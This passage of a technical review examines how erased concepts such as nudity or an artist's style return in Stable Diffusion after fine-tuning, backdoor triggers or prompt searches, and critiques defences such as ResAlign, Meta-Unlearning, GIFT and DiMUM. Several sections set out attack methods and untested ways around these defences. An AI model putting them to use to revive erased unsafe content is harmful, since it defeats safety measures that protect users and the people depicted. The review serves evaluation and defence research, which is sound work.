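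Braun and colleagues tested six erasure methods, including AdvUnlearn, RECE and Receler, which search during erasure for other inputs that produce the concept. The most persistent version of the backdoor spread its changes across the U-Net. After erasure, its trigger still produced the erased object in 71.6% of images on average and 94.4% at most. The classifier chose among ten classes, so about 10% would be expected by chance. For celebrities, the highest rate was 82.5%. Backdoors that changed less of the model worked best when they happened to change the same part as the erasure method. Receler resisted the backdoors better than most methods, but it damaged the model's ability to draw other celebrities.

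Nobody trains the model after the erasure, so this isn't a relearning attack, but it exposes a gap in tests that always begin with a clean copy of Stable Diffusion. If a developer erases a concept from a model obtained elsewhere, fine-tuning and prompt tests that use the concept's usual name may fail to detect the concept, even though someone who knows the trigger can still generate it.

### Fine-tuning followed by a search for prompts

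A last kind of staged attack fine-tunes the weights first and then searches for prompts. Fine-tuning might restore a model's ability to draw golf balls without restoring the link from the words "golf ball". The usual test, which counts golf balls in images generated from plain prompts, would then show little revival, while a search for unusual prompts would find much more. Fine-tuning might also remove the weakness that an earlier prompt attack relied on, so the search has to be rerun on the fine-tuned weights.

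To measure what the combination adds, an evaluator needs to test both plain and searched prompts before and after fine-tuning. Suppose plain prompts produce no golf balls before fine-tuning, searching for prompts alone succeeds 20% of the time, and fine-tuning alone succeeds 25% of the time. If the two worked independently, the combination would succeed in $1-0.8\times0.75=40\%$ of cases. A result of 70% would suggest that fine-tuning had created ways of producing golf balls that work only with an unusual prompt. The search should have the same budget before and after fine-tuning, because a longer search could also raise the success rate.

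Published threat models tend to treat prompt attacks and attacks on the weights separately. Deng and colleagues list them as two families. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) defines an adaptive adversary who may inspect the released model but attacks only through prompts.

The nearest thing to a combined measurement is *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), which benchmarks safety after harmless fine-tuning. It reports that such fine-tuning leaves models open to jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get around a safety measure. However, its robustness score is the change in harmful output on a set of harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate what a fresh search on the fine-tuned weights would add. No published diffusion experiment appears to report all four results at equal search budgets.

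## Can a model be unlearned against simulated fine-tuning attacks?

Simulating fine-tuning during unlearning can greatly reduce how much of an erased concept returns after ordinary training on harmless images. The protection is weaker when the new training images show the concept, and few tests have used attacks designed to defeat the defence. Most of the evidence comes from ResAlign, a defence that simulates fine-tuning attacks. IMMA and Meta-Unlearning also simulate fine-tuning, but vary it less. GIFT borrows their structure without simulating an attack.

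### Penalising what comes back

Most erasure methods consider only the weights that the developer is about to release. Li and colleagues also consider the weights that fine-tuning would produce from them:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{ft}})-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right].$$

Here $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the result of a practice run that starts from $\theta$, so the bracket measures the harm regained during practice. Collecting terms gives

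$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\beta\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{ft}})+\alpha R(\theta).$$

ResAlign therefore minimises a weighted average of the harm before and after simulated fine-tuning, plus the usual utility term. The weight on harm after fine-tuning is $\beta$, so $\beta=0$ is ordinary unlearning and $\beta=1$ ignores harm in the released model itself. After actual fine-tuning on DreamBench++, the inappropriate rate (IP) was 0.017 with $\beta=0.9$, compared with 0.094 with $\beta=0.1$ and 0.160 with $\beta=1$.

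### A shortcut through the practice run

To lower $L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{ft}})$, the defender needs to know how a small change in the starting weights would affect the final weights. The direct method traces this effect back through every training step, but on Stable Diffusion v1.4 a single A100 graphics card had enough memory for only three steps. The alternative that needs the least computation assumes that a change in the starting weights carries over unchanged to the final weights, which ignores how the training in between would alter that change.

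ResAlign instead treats the practice run as if it had solved this problem:

$$\theta_{\text{ft}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{ft}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2.$$

The minimum value of this expression is called the Moreau envelope of the fine-tuning loss. The squared term penalises distance from the starting weights, and a larger $\gamma$ allows more movement. At the minimum, the two terms balance:

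$$\nabla L_{\text{ft}}(\theta_{\text{ft}})+\frac{1}{\gamma}(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta)=0.$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\theta$ shows how the end depends on the start, and the chain rule then gives the gradient that the defender needs:

$$x=(I+\gamma H_{\text{ft}})^{-1}g_{\text{harm}}.$$

$g_{\text{harm}}$ is the gradient of the harm loss at the end of the practice run, and $H_{\text{ft}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss at the same point. The formula discounts directions in which the fine-tuning loss curves steeply upwards. Training pulls the weights to nearly the same place in those directions wherever they started, so changing the starting weights has little effect. The practice run uses ordinary training without the distance penalty.

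The matrix is far too large to invert, so ResAlign approximates $x$ by Richardson iteration, starting from $x_0=0$:

$$x_{k+1}=g_{\text{harm}}-\gamma H_{\text{ft}}\,x_k.$$

Standard software can compute the product $H_{\text{ft}}x_k$ without storing the matrix. For example, for a single weight with $\gamma=1$, a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 0.5, the exact answer is 0.667, and the first five iterates are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688. The first iterate is the answer from the method that needs less compute. ResAlign stops after five iterates.

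With a curvature of 2, the exact answer is 0.333, but the iterates are 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11. The iteration is guaranteed to converge only if every eigenvalue of $\gamma H_{\text{ft}}$ lies between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues report quick convergence at $\gamma=1$ and instability at larger values. They attribute the instability to variance in the estimate, but eigenvalues outside this range would produce similar behavior.

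The envelope also describes the practice runs only roughly. For a short run of plain gradient descent, it matches the effect of curvature when $\gamma$ equals the learning rate times the number of steps. In ResAlign's practice runs that product is at most 0.003, so $\gamma=1$ makes the curvature correction more than 300 times too strong. Setting $\gamma=1$ may suit the runs that use Adam better, because Adam rescales its steps. The approximation is better justified by its results. On DiffusionDB it gave an IP of about 0.07 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.16 for the faster method, and raised the training time only from 50 to 58 minutes.

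### Up to 96 kinds of practice

A defender can't know how somebody will fine-tune the model, so ResAlign picks the settings for its simulated fine-tuning runs at random and averages the runs' gradients. A run lasts 5, 10, 20 or 30 steps and uses one of three learning rates. It uses either the plain denoising loss or DreamBooth's version with prior preservation, either full or LoRA training, and either SGD or Adam. Li and colleagues left out some of the 96 possible combinations because they were unstable. The images come from 100 prompts, taken from a mixture of DiffusionDB and unsafe collections.

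Varying the images seems to matter more than any other part of the method. On DreamBench++, IP after fine-tuning was 0.227 without simulated fine-tuning and 0.183 when the simulation used fixed data and settings. It fell to 0.032 when the data varied, and to 0.019 when the settings varied too. The step from fixed to varied data accounts for 72% of the total reduction, although that share might change if the components were added in another order.

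The kind of training used in practice also matters:

| Practice runs | IP after full fine-tuning | After LoRA | After LyCORIS | After SVDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full only | 0.028 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| LoRA only | 0.096 | 0.045 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| both | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

Simulating both full fine-tuning and LoRA attacks during unlearning also helped against LyCORIS and SVDiff, two compact fine-tuning methods that were not simulated for any of these models. But a model unlearned against only one kind of attack had an IP two to three times as high after the other kind, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which kind the defender left out.

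A defence can lose its advantage when an attacker uses an optimiser it wasn't designed for. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a defence designed to slow relearning by gradient descent. When the relearning used Adam instead, Stable Diffusion models with this defence were about as vulnerable as models unlearned by existing methods.

### How much comes back?

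ResAlign had the lowest IP in the comparison by Li and colleagues, both before and after 200 steps of fine-tuning. The unedited v1.4 model had an IP of 0.360.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | Rise on DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResAlign | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.07 |
| RECE | 0.043 | 0.074 | 0.116 | 0.07 |
| IMMA | not reported | 0.075 | 0.132 | – |
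| Meta-Unlearning | not reported | 0.113 | 0.152 | – |
| ResAlign with ESD's loss | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.118 | 0.06 |
| ResAlign with CA's loss | 0.123 | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.04 |

Much of ResAlign's advantage on DiffusionDB comes from its low starting point. Its IP rose by about as much as that of RECE, which does no practice fine-tuning. However, AdvUnlearn showed that a model that starts with a low IP doesn't necessarily end with one. And on DreamBench++, ResAlign's IP rose little more than half as much as RECE's.

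Simulating fine-tuning did not guarantee success either. RECE, which does not simulate it, did slightly better than IMMA and much better than Meta-Unlearning. The test may have favoured ResAlign over IMMA and Meta-Unlearning. ResAlign's simulated fine-tuning used DiffusionDB images, though not the ones in the test, whereas Meta-Unlearning simulates fine-tuning only on the concept it is meant to block.

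ResAlign's lead was smaller with a second detector and different prompts. That detector flagged 5.5% of ResAlign's images and 8.2% of ESD's after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, compared with 18.5% for the original model.

ResAlign did well in tests resembling benign use. After DreamBooth training on a dog, IP was 0.002, and after LoRA training on Pokémon it was 0.003. The models learned these subjects about as well as the unedited v1.4 did. IP also stayed low during harmless runs of up to 500 steps, far longer than any simulated run. On the larger SDXL model, IP rose from 0.033 to 0.059 after LoRA training on DiffusionDB.

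The default version uses the negative denoising loss as its harm term, which teaches the model to draw unsafe prompts badly. The results include mosaics, streaks and unfinished images, and harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones can trigger the same distortions. General image quality fell only a little, with an FID of 18.2 compared with 16.9 for v1.4.

Developers who want a coherent, safe picture instead can use ResAlign with the loss from ESD, or from CA (concept ablation), which redirects a concept to a harmless one. IP in the table is higher with both losses, although these models went through LoRA training and the default version went through full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on DiffusionDB raised IP no more than it did with the default loss, so the final scores are worse because the initial erasure was weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that these losses may be harder to optimise.

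### When the new images are unsafe

Li and colleagues also varied the share of unsafe images in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%. ResAlign's IP rose with that share but stayed below the other methods' throughout. The test partly resembled ResAlign's training, because its practice data had also contained unsafe images.

When all the images are unsafe, the concept largely returns. In two variants of such a run, IP reached 0.24, about two-thirds of the original model's 0.360.

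Li and colleagues reply that perfect resistance to harmful data may be impossible, but that a defence is still worthwhile if it protects benign users, who do most of the fine-tuning, and makes relearning harder. This is reasonable, but an evaluator would need to measure how much harder by counting the steps a ResAlign model and a plainly erased one each need to reach the same IP on unsafe images. IP after a fixed number of steps doesn't give the ratio between those two counts.

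### What did the adaptive tests adapt?

The appendix to the ResAlign paper describes two adaptive attacks. Li and colleagues say defending against such attacks is not their main focus, and that they wanted to see whether someone could bypass ResAlign with minimal effort.

One attack modifies the loss. ResAlign shapes the region around the released weights $\theta_{\text{def}}$, so the attack rewards the model for leaving it:

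$$L_{\text{escape}}(\theta')=L_{\text{ft}}(\theta')-\lambda\,\lVert\theta'-\theta_{\text{def}}\rVert_p.$$

The distance is either the sum of the absolute weight changes ($p=1$) or the straight-line distance ($p=2$). The two versions each gave an IP of about 0.03 on DreamBench++ and 0.05 on DiffusionDB, compared with 0.019 and 0.069 after ordinary fine-tuning. On unsafe images, both versions gave the 0.24 mentioned above. Li and colleagues consider these results largely comparable to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

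This attack targets an assumption of the defence, but its extra term only pushes the weights further along whatever path they have already taken and contains no information about the concept. The test suggests that distance alone doesn't defeat ResAlign, at least at the one value of $\lambda$ tried. Even this is uncertain, because the results don't include how far the weights moved or how well the model could still generate images. The weights may have moved too little to leave the region, or so far that the model broke, which would also give a low IP.

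The other attack divides the usual 200 steps into four equal stages. It trains on harmless images in the first two stages, milder unsafe images in the third and the full unsafe set in the last. IP didn't rise substantially until the last stage, so Li and colleagues conclude that the schedule cannot bypass ResAlign without enough unsafe images.

They also mention that the staged run raised IP more than training on single datasets did. If those datasets include the unsafe one, the staged run raised IP more with at most half as many steps on unsafe images, which would suggest that the harmless stages helped. Training on the same images in shuffled order could test this.

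The two tests cover one modified loss and one schedule in which only the data changed, but not the two combined. They don't include a term that protects image quality, a target from the original model, weights that vary with noise level, a choice of layers or a search over settings. They also don't include a search for prompts after fine-tuning, although optimised prompts recovered nudity from ResAlign in 34% of attempts before any fine-tuning, compared with 25% for AdvUnlearn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may emerge.

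### Random drift or a chosen direction?

Li and colleagues explain ResAlign's success in terms of curvature. They write the fine-tuned weights as $\theta+\xi$ and expand the harm loss to second order:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\xi)-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right]\approx \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\cdot\mathbb{E}[\xi]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\xi^{\top}H_{\text{harm}}\,\xi\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\text{Tr}(H_{\text{harm}}).$$

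Here $d$ is the number of weights, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the whole change, and the trace $\text{Tr}(H_{\text{harm}})$ adds up the curvature of the harm loss along every weight. This result, Proposition 1 of the paper, assumes that the change $\xi$ is small, averages to zero and favours no direction. The gradient term then disappears, so reducing the regained harm amounts to reducing the trace. According to the paper, ResAlign therefore leads the model to a flat region, where the weights can shift without bringing much harm back.

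A small trace doesn't ensure flatness, because large positive and negative curvatures can cancel, as Li and colleagues note. The assumption about direction is a bigger problem. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the harm loss is $(0.2, 0)$, and the curvatures are 1 and −1. The trace is zero, so under the proposition no harm returns on average. But a step of 0.1 along the first weight raises the harm loss by 0.025, of which 0.02 comes from the gradient term that averages to zero in the proposition. An attacker with pictures of the concept can follow that gradient.

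Harmless fine-tuning also moves the weights in a particular direction, since it follows the gradient of its own loss. Li and colleagues assume that it has no particular direction, and defend this as a reasonable abstraction because ResAlign simulates fine-tuning on varied data and settings. Their own ablation is evidence against the assumption, because varying the images used in the simulated fine-tuning reduced IP from 0.183 to 0.032. The choice of images would hardly matter if fine-tuning had no particular direction.

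The Moreau envelope adds the assumption that fine-tuning ends near the starting weights. This describes ordinary personalisation well, because training too hard ruins the model. But an attacker can train for much longer, provided the images stay good enough for his purposes.

These problems affect the explanation of ResAlign more than the method itself. ResAlign calculates its penalty from simulated fine-tuning runs, so it can prepare the model for the directions those runs take, whatever the trace is. But the theory gives no reason to expect protection against runs that differ greatly from the simulated ones. An evaluator could test how far the protection extends by recording the gradient of the harm loss during an attack. If the gradient starts small and grows after a few dozen steps, the protection is local to the model's starting weights.

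### IMMA and the poor starting point

*IMMA* (2023) aims to learn a poor initialisation, meaning weights from which it is hard to learn an unwanted concept. The inner level of its optimisation simulates an attack by lowering the fine-tuning loss on the concept, and the outer level changes the weights to raise that loss again. The method is meant to keep erased concepts from returning and to prevent unwanted personalisation, such as copying a painter's style.

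Abdalla and colleagues point out that IMMA needs separate preparation for each fine-tuning method, so a model prepared for DreamBooth is not prepared for LoRA. In their tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an IMMA model produced only noise when they fine-tuned it on generated images in Van Gogh's style. IMMA also made models worse at learning harmless subjects. A model protected against learning a particular toy tortoise, for example, had trouble learning a bass guitar.

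This resistance is much stronger than the modest protection that Li, Wang and colleagues measured. The experiments used different base models and measures, so IMMA's strength may depend heavily on the setup. An attacker can still change both the learning rate and the wording of the prompts.

### Meta-Unlearning and self-destruction

Meta-Unlearning practises on images of the erased concept and tries to make relearning both slow and destructive. It adds an objective to an existing erasure method, which Gao and colleagues write as

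$$\min_\theta\; -L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta_{\text{ft}};D_{\text{con}})-\zeta\left[L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta_{\text{ft}};D_{\text{ret}})-L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta;D_{\text{ret}})\right].$$

$D_{\text{con}}$ contains images of the concept, and $D_{\text{ret}}$ contains related harmless ones. The first term keeps the concept's loss high after practice. The bracket, weighted by $\zeta$, rewards any damage that practice does to the harmless images. For one practice step of size $h$, the objective is roughly

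$$-L_{\text{con}}(\theta)+h\,\lVert g_{\text{con}}\rVert^2+h\,\zeta\; g_{\text{con}}\cdot g_{\text{ret}}.$$

Lowering it shrinks the concept's gradient, which slows relearning. It also makes the inner product of the two gradients negative, which causes self-destruction.

Gao and colleagues added the objective to six erased versions of v1.4 and then fine-tuned them on unsafe images. Each cell below gives the percentage of images that a nudity detector flagged, first without the added objective and then with it. The detector flagged 97.2% of the original model's images.

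| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | 50 unsafe steps | 300 unsafe steps | 300 harmless steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, weak | 6.3 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 8.5 | 34.5 / 26.1 | 14.8 / 4.2 |
| ESD-u, strong | 3.5 / 0.0 | 26.8 / 3.5 | 33.8 / 26.8 | 6.3 / 2.8 |
| ESD, all U-Net layers | 6.3 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 2.1 | 55.6 / 33.1 | 14.8 / 5.6 |
| SDD | 1.4 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 20.4 | 54.2 / 48.6 | 18.3 / 7.8 |
| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 36.6 / 24.7 | 36.6 / 25.4 | 26.8 / 4.2 |
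| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 16.2 / 7.0 | 22.5 / 13.4 | 7.8 / 5.6 |

For several methods, the protection weakens as the attack continues. With ESD on all U-Net layers, protection lowered the score by 93% after 50 steps but by only 40% after 300. With weak ESD-u, the protected model needed 300 steps to reach a score that the plain model reached between 100 and 200. An attacker would therefore have to train 1.5 to 3 times as long, which is a real but modest increase at these run lengths. Each of the 142 images accounts for 0.7 points, so small gaps in score represent only a handful of images.

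The evidence for self-destruction is thin. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a protected UCE model on unsafe images for 12 steps and tracked its pictures of the related harmless concept "woman". After one step, the picture had no human features. The pictures then improved, though their quality stayed fairly low, so continued training repaired part of the damage even without a loss term for that purpose. General quality scores are available only from before the attack, so they don't show whether the attacker ends up with a usable model.

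The inner product of the gradients trended downwards during training, but it fluctuated a lot, and Gao and colleagues measured it in a run that trained only one cross-attention layer.

Strong ESD-u with the added objective scored between 25 and 27 after an attack, whether the attack used SGD, SGD with momentum or Adam. Longer practice seemed to weaken the protection, as the score after an attack rose from 26.8 with one practice step to 28.2 with three and 32.4 with five. This would be surprising, but the comparison may have mixed up two models, because the image-quality figures listed for one practice step are identical to those of the plain ESD-u model.

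Li and colleagues say ResAlign does better than Meta-Unlearning because Meta-Unlearning ignores how the fine-tuned weights depend on the starting weights, and because it simulates fine-tuning with fixed data and settings. The first reason doesn't match the published method, since Gao and colleagues describe passing gradients back through the simulated fine-tuning step. ResAlign's ablation better supports the second. Meta-Unlearning also takes about 12 hours to train, compared with one hour for ResAlign.

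### GIFT, which has no simulated attacker

GIFT also has two levels. On one, Abdalla and colleagues train the whole U-Net on harmless images with the denoising loss. On the other, they change only the cross-attention layers, raising the denoising loss on the unwanted concept and scrambling the network's internal activations for it. Neither level simulates an attack, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's fine-tuning method.

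GIFT argues that its two levels work together better than a simple sum of the losses would. Taking a step on the harmless loss and then one on the immunisation loss adds a term proportional to $H_{\text{imm}}\,g_{\text{safe}}$ to the combined update, where $H_{\text{imm}}$ is the curvature of the immunisation loss and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the gradient of the harmless loss. This term tends to bring the two gradients into closer agreement, which partly supports the argument. But the same term appears whenever training alternates between two losses, as GIFT's algorithm does, so it is not specific to the two-level formulation.

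Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on v1.5 with 26 objects, ten painters' styles and explicit images, using separate pictures for the defence and the attack. Against DreamBooth, GIFT protected the objects about as well as IMMA and did less damage to harmless subjects. The model had presumably never seen these particular objects, such as the toy tortoise, so the object tests measure resistance to learning something new more than to relearning an unlearned concept.

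The Van Gogh test is closer to a test of relearning. The GIFT model showed no sign of Van Gogh's style until about step 600, long after the ESD model had relearned it. The GIFT model then began to reproduce the training pictures, but it could not apply the style to a cat when prompted. The attack used only 20 pictures, which makes memorisation more likely, so a larger set would better test whether the style itself can return. GIFT also resisted LoRA fine-tuning in a separate test.

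After protecting a model from relearning explicit content, Abdalla and colleagues trained it for another 1,000 steps on a single harmless prompt. This improved its harmless images and made it more resistant to relearning, whereas harmless fine-tuning normally weakens an erasure. They leave the cause to future work. Most users would train on much more varied data, where the effect may not hold.

GIFT doesn't prepare for a particular kind of fine-tuning, so there are no specific settings that an attacker would need to avoid. An attacker could still train for longer, use more pictures or choose a loss that targets the scrambled activations. Abdalla and colleagues expect that more sophisticated methods might get around it.

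## Can erasure be made stable without simulating an attacker?

Three methods have reduced revival in some tests without simulating fine-tuning, but none has been tested against an attack designed to defeat it. DiMUM is meant to leave the weights at a point where further training on harmless data has nothing to correct. LCFDSD is intended to move harmful images so far from harmless ones that relearning them becomes difficult. Projected-gradient hardening restricts the directions in which the defender changes the weights.

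### New pictures for old captions

DiMUM (Diffusion Model Unlearning by Memorization) comes from the same December 2025 paper as DiMRA, the long run of training on everything except the erased concept. To erase golf balls, the defender takes captions that mention golf balls, attaches them to pictures of parachutes, for example, and trains the model on these mismatched pairs as well as on the retain set. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the loss is

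$$L_{\text{DiMUM}}(\theta)=L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta;D_r)+\beta\,L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta;D'_u),$$

where $D_r$ is the retain set, $D'_u$ contains the mismatched pairs and $\beta$ sets the balance.

DiMUM avoids the low-noise mismatch that Yuan and colleagues see in redirected targets. Its pictures actually show parachutes, so the added noise is a sensible target at every noise level.

Both terms are ordinary denoising losses, so training can converge. Yuan and colleagues argue that it converges to a new local minimum of the retain term. DiMRA minimizes nearly the same loss on similar images, so its gradient at that minimum should be close to zero and the weights should barely change.

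The argument assumes that the mismatched pairs barely shift the retain term's minimum, which isn't true in general. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, with a retain loss of $w^2$ and a loss of $(w-1)^2$ on the mismatched pairs. With $\beta=1$, the combined minimum is at $w=0.5$, where the retain loss has a gradient of 1, so DiMRA would pull the weight back towards 0. A large network may have enough capacity to learn both tasks separately, which would make the assumption reasonable.

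Even then, the argument covers only training data that resembles the retain set. A user fine-tunes on watercolours because the model doesn't yet draw them well, so its loss on those pictures isn't at a minimum. The loss should be even higher on correctly captioned pictures of golf balls, because DiMUM has taught the model to draw parachutes for those captions, so an attacker who has such pictures would start with a large gradient.

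### Is convergence the reason it works?

DiMUM clearly reduced revival of the erased class under the DiMRA attack. The table shows the highest share of images in which a classifier recognised that class during the attack. These results are for the small CIFAR-10 model, with an attacker who had the defender's own retain set.

| Method and unlearning steps | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer |
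|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn, 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| SalUn, 20,000 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| DiMUM, 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| DiMUM, 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The length of unlearning mattered about as much as the method. DiMUM after 10,000 steps performed about as well as SalUn after 20,000. After 40,000 steps of DiMUM, which is 4% as long as the original training, DiMRA brought back birds, cats and deer in fewer than 6% of images. DiMUM also damaged the other classes less than SalUn did.

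The defender used Abstractionism as the substitute for Van Gogh's style. Each cell below lists the DiMUM figure first and the SalUn figure second.

| Unlearning steps | Van Gogh, highest share during DiMRA | Abstractionism, lowest share during DiMRA | FID before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.17 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.09 | 42.7 / 43.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.59 / 0.09 | 40.9 / 41.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 / 0.09 | 0.91 / 0.40 | 48.1 / 41.0 |

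DiMUM had its clearest advantage after 2,000 steps, when the Van Gogh style hardly returned and image quality matched SalUn's. After 5,000 steps, its lead in robustness was small and its images were worse. Yuan and colleagues attribute the worse images to the model being too large to converge in 5,000 steps. But if the weights hadn't reached the new minimum after 5,000 steps, convergence can't explain why the style hardly returned after only 2,000.

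Yuan and colleagues cite as evidence for convergence that Van Gogh's style usually returned least in the models that kept drawing Abstractionism during the attack. Some correlation is inevitable, because both scores describe what the attacked model draws for Van Gogh prompts, and a picture in one style is less likely to count as the other. A better test would measure the gradient of the retain loss before the attack and check whether a small gradient predicts little revival.

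Yuan and colleagues tested DiMUM against only one attack, DiMRA, which wasn't designed to defeat it. The images DiMRA fine-tunes on are also the kind that the argument for DiMUM covers best. An adaptive test would fine-tune on pictures of the erased concept, and a test of benign use would need harmless pictures that differ from the retain set.

### Pushing harmful images away

LCFDSD relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill while learning a new one. In *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024) keep training the model on clean images during unlearning so that it forgets the harmful ones. They hope harmful images will then be so unfamiliar that learning them is a new task, which would be difficult and would damage the model's other abilities. That hope is doubtful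 for diffusion models, since DreamBooth teaches them new subjects so easily.

The method adds a contrastive loss, which pulls similar items together and pushes different ones apart. If $f$ is the latent that the model predicts for a harmful caption, and $m_h$ and $m_c$ are the average harmful and clean latents, the loss for that caption is

$$\lVert f-m_h\rVert^2-\lambda_c\max\left(0,\;\lVert f-m_c\rVert^2-l\right).$$

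Pan and colleagues set $\lambda_c=1$ and $l=0$. The squares of $f$ then cancel, leaving $-2f\cdot(m_h-m_c)$ plus a constant if the averages stay fixed. This pushes $f$ away from the clean images with the same force at any distance, so the term has no minimum. The rest of the loss has to limit how far $f$ moves, and Pan and colleagues give the term a very small weight.

The rest is the ordinary denoising loss on clean images and an altered target for harmful ones. One variant of LCFDSD, latent transformation, shifts the latent that the model predicts for a harmful caption. The other, noise guidance, trains on harmful images with noise whose average isn't zero, so the model learns to remove a kind of noise that isn't present when it generates images.

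In the main experiments, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful images for only 20 steps. On nudity, this raised the inappropriate rate (IP) of an ESD model from 0.25 to 0.34. In ESD models first trained further with LCFDSD, IP fell from 0.26 to 0.19 with latent transformation and from 0.22 to 0.20 with noise guidance. The attack therefore didn't revive nudity in these models, but LCFDSD had hardly improved the erasure before the attack. Each score comes from only 100 prompts, and an image counted as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

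A stronger version, trained for 2,000 steps instead of 200 and on more data, had an IP of 0.7% before the attack and 3.5% after 200 steps of harmful fine-tuning. These percentages match one and five images out of 142. Its FID was worse, at 30.2 compared with 14.4 for the unedited v1.4.

Harmful fine-tuning did little damage to the attacker's model. It raised FID by 2.7 to 3.7 points for models trained with noise guidance, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for v1.4 and plain ESD. In another test, the score for unsafe content dropped suddenly after about 80 steps, and image quality also fell. Pan and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest that it may be catastrophic forgetting. An attacker who checked the model regularly could stop before the drop.

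### A worse result in another laboratory

Li and colleagues found a much larger loss of image quality when they compared LCFDSD with ResAlign. FID was 16.9 for the original model, 31.7 for latent transformation and 47.2 for noise guidance, whereas Pan and colleagues had reported about 19 for the standard version of noise guidance. The two teams' scores for v1.4 differ by only 2.5 points, so different ways of measuring FID probably don't explain the gap. Li and colleagues may have tested a more heavily trained version, since the stronger model in Pan and colleagues' paper also had an FID of about 30.

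Both variants also started out less safe than plain ESD, with an IP of 0.079 for noise guidance and 0.183 for latent transformation, and they were still less safe after harmless fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict the original results, because LCFDSD was meant to resist fine-tuning on harmful images and Li and colleagues used harmless ones. But plain ESD would have been the safer base model for ordinary personalisation.

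Pan and colleagues describe an attack that would target their defence directly. The attacker would first train the model to bring clean and harmful latents closer together, then fine-tune it in the usual way. This would be both a modified-loss and a multi-stage attack, and Pan and colleagues leave it for future research. An evaluator could test it on a harmless concept, with an equally long run of plain fine-tuning as the control.

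### Hardening by projection

Projected-gradient hardening, published in April 2026, starts from a model that another method has already erased. Aladawi and colleagues adapted it from a technique for unlearning in image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. The defender chooses harmless concepts that resemble the erased one. For golf balls these include ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs.
2. The defender runs the U-Net on prompts for these concepts and records the inputs to each trainable layer, called activations.
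3. For each layer, the defender finds the main directions in which the activations vary and keeps enough of them to account for a share $\gamma$ of the total. These directions span a subspace, and the matrix $P$ projects onto it.
4. The defender trains the model for 100 more steps. At each step, the gradient $G$ for a layer becomes $G-GP$, which removes the part that lies in the subspace.

For ESD models, the extra training continues with ESD's own loss. For UCE and Receler, it uses the denoising loss on the harmless prompts.

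The projection protects the harmless concepts. If a layer with weights $W$ receives an input $r$ that lies in the subspace, a projected update leaves $Wr$ unchanged. For example, suppose the harmless activations all point along $(1,0)$ and the gradient for one row of $W$ is $(0.3,0.4)$. Projection reduces the gradient to $(0,0.4)$, so the first weight doesn't change. Real activations lie only partly in the subspace, so their protection is approximate. At $\gamma=0.7$, the directions left out can account for up to 30% of the total.

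### Van Gogh stayed away, golf balls came back

Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned the hardened models in the same ten stages as the unhardened ones and used the same 30% recognition threshold for revival. They tested only two erased concepts on one old model, Stable Diffusion v1.4. The percentages below are the highest recognition rates at any checkpoint.

| Erased model | Concept | Without hardening | With the best settings |
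|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Van Gogh | checkpoint 6, 71.4% | no revival, 28.6% |
| ESD-u | golf balls | checkpoint 1, 75% | checkpoint 4, 40% |
| ESD-x | golf balls | checkpoint 4, 55% | checkpoint 4 |
| ESD-x | Van Gogh | no revival, 19% | no revival, 14% |
| UCE | Van Gogh | no revival, 24% | no revival, 14% |
| Receler | golf balls | no revival, 20% | no revival, 25% |
| Receler | Van Gogh | no revival, 0% | no revival, 0% |

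The drop from 71.4% to 28.6% for Van Gogh is large, but the claim that hardening eliminated revival depends on the second score being 1.4 points below the threshold. The number of test images may also have been small. The Van Gogh scores equal five sevenths and two sevenths, as 21 images could give, and nearly all the golf-ball scores are multiples of 5%, as 20 images would give. If there were 21 Van Gogh images, one more recognised picture would have put the score above the threshold.

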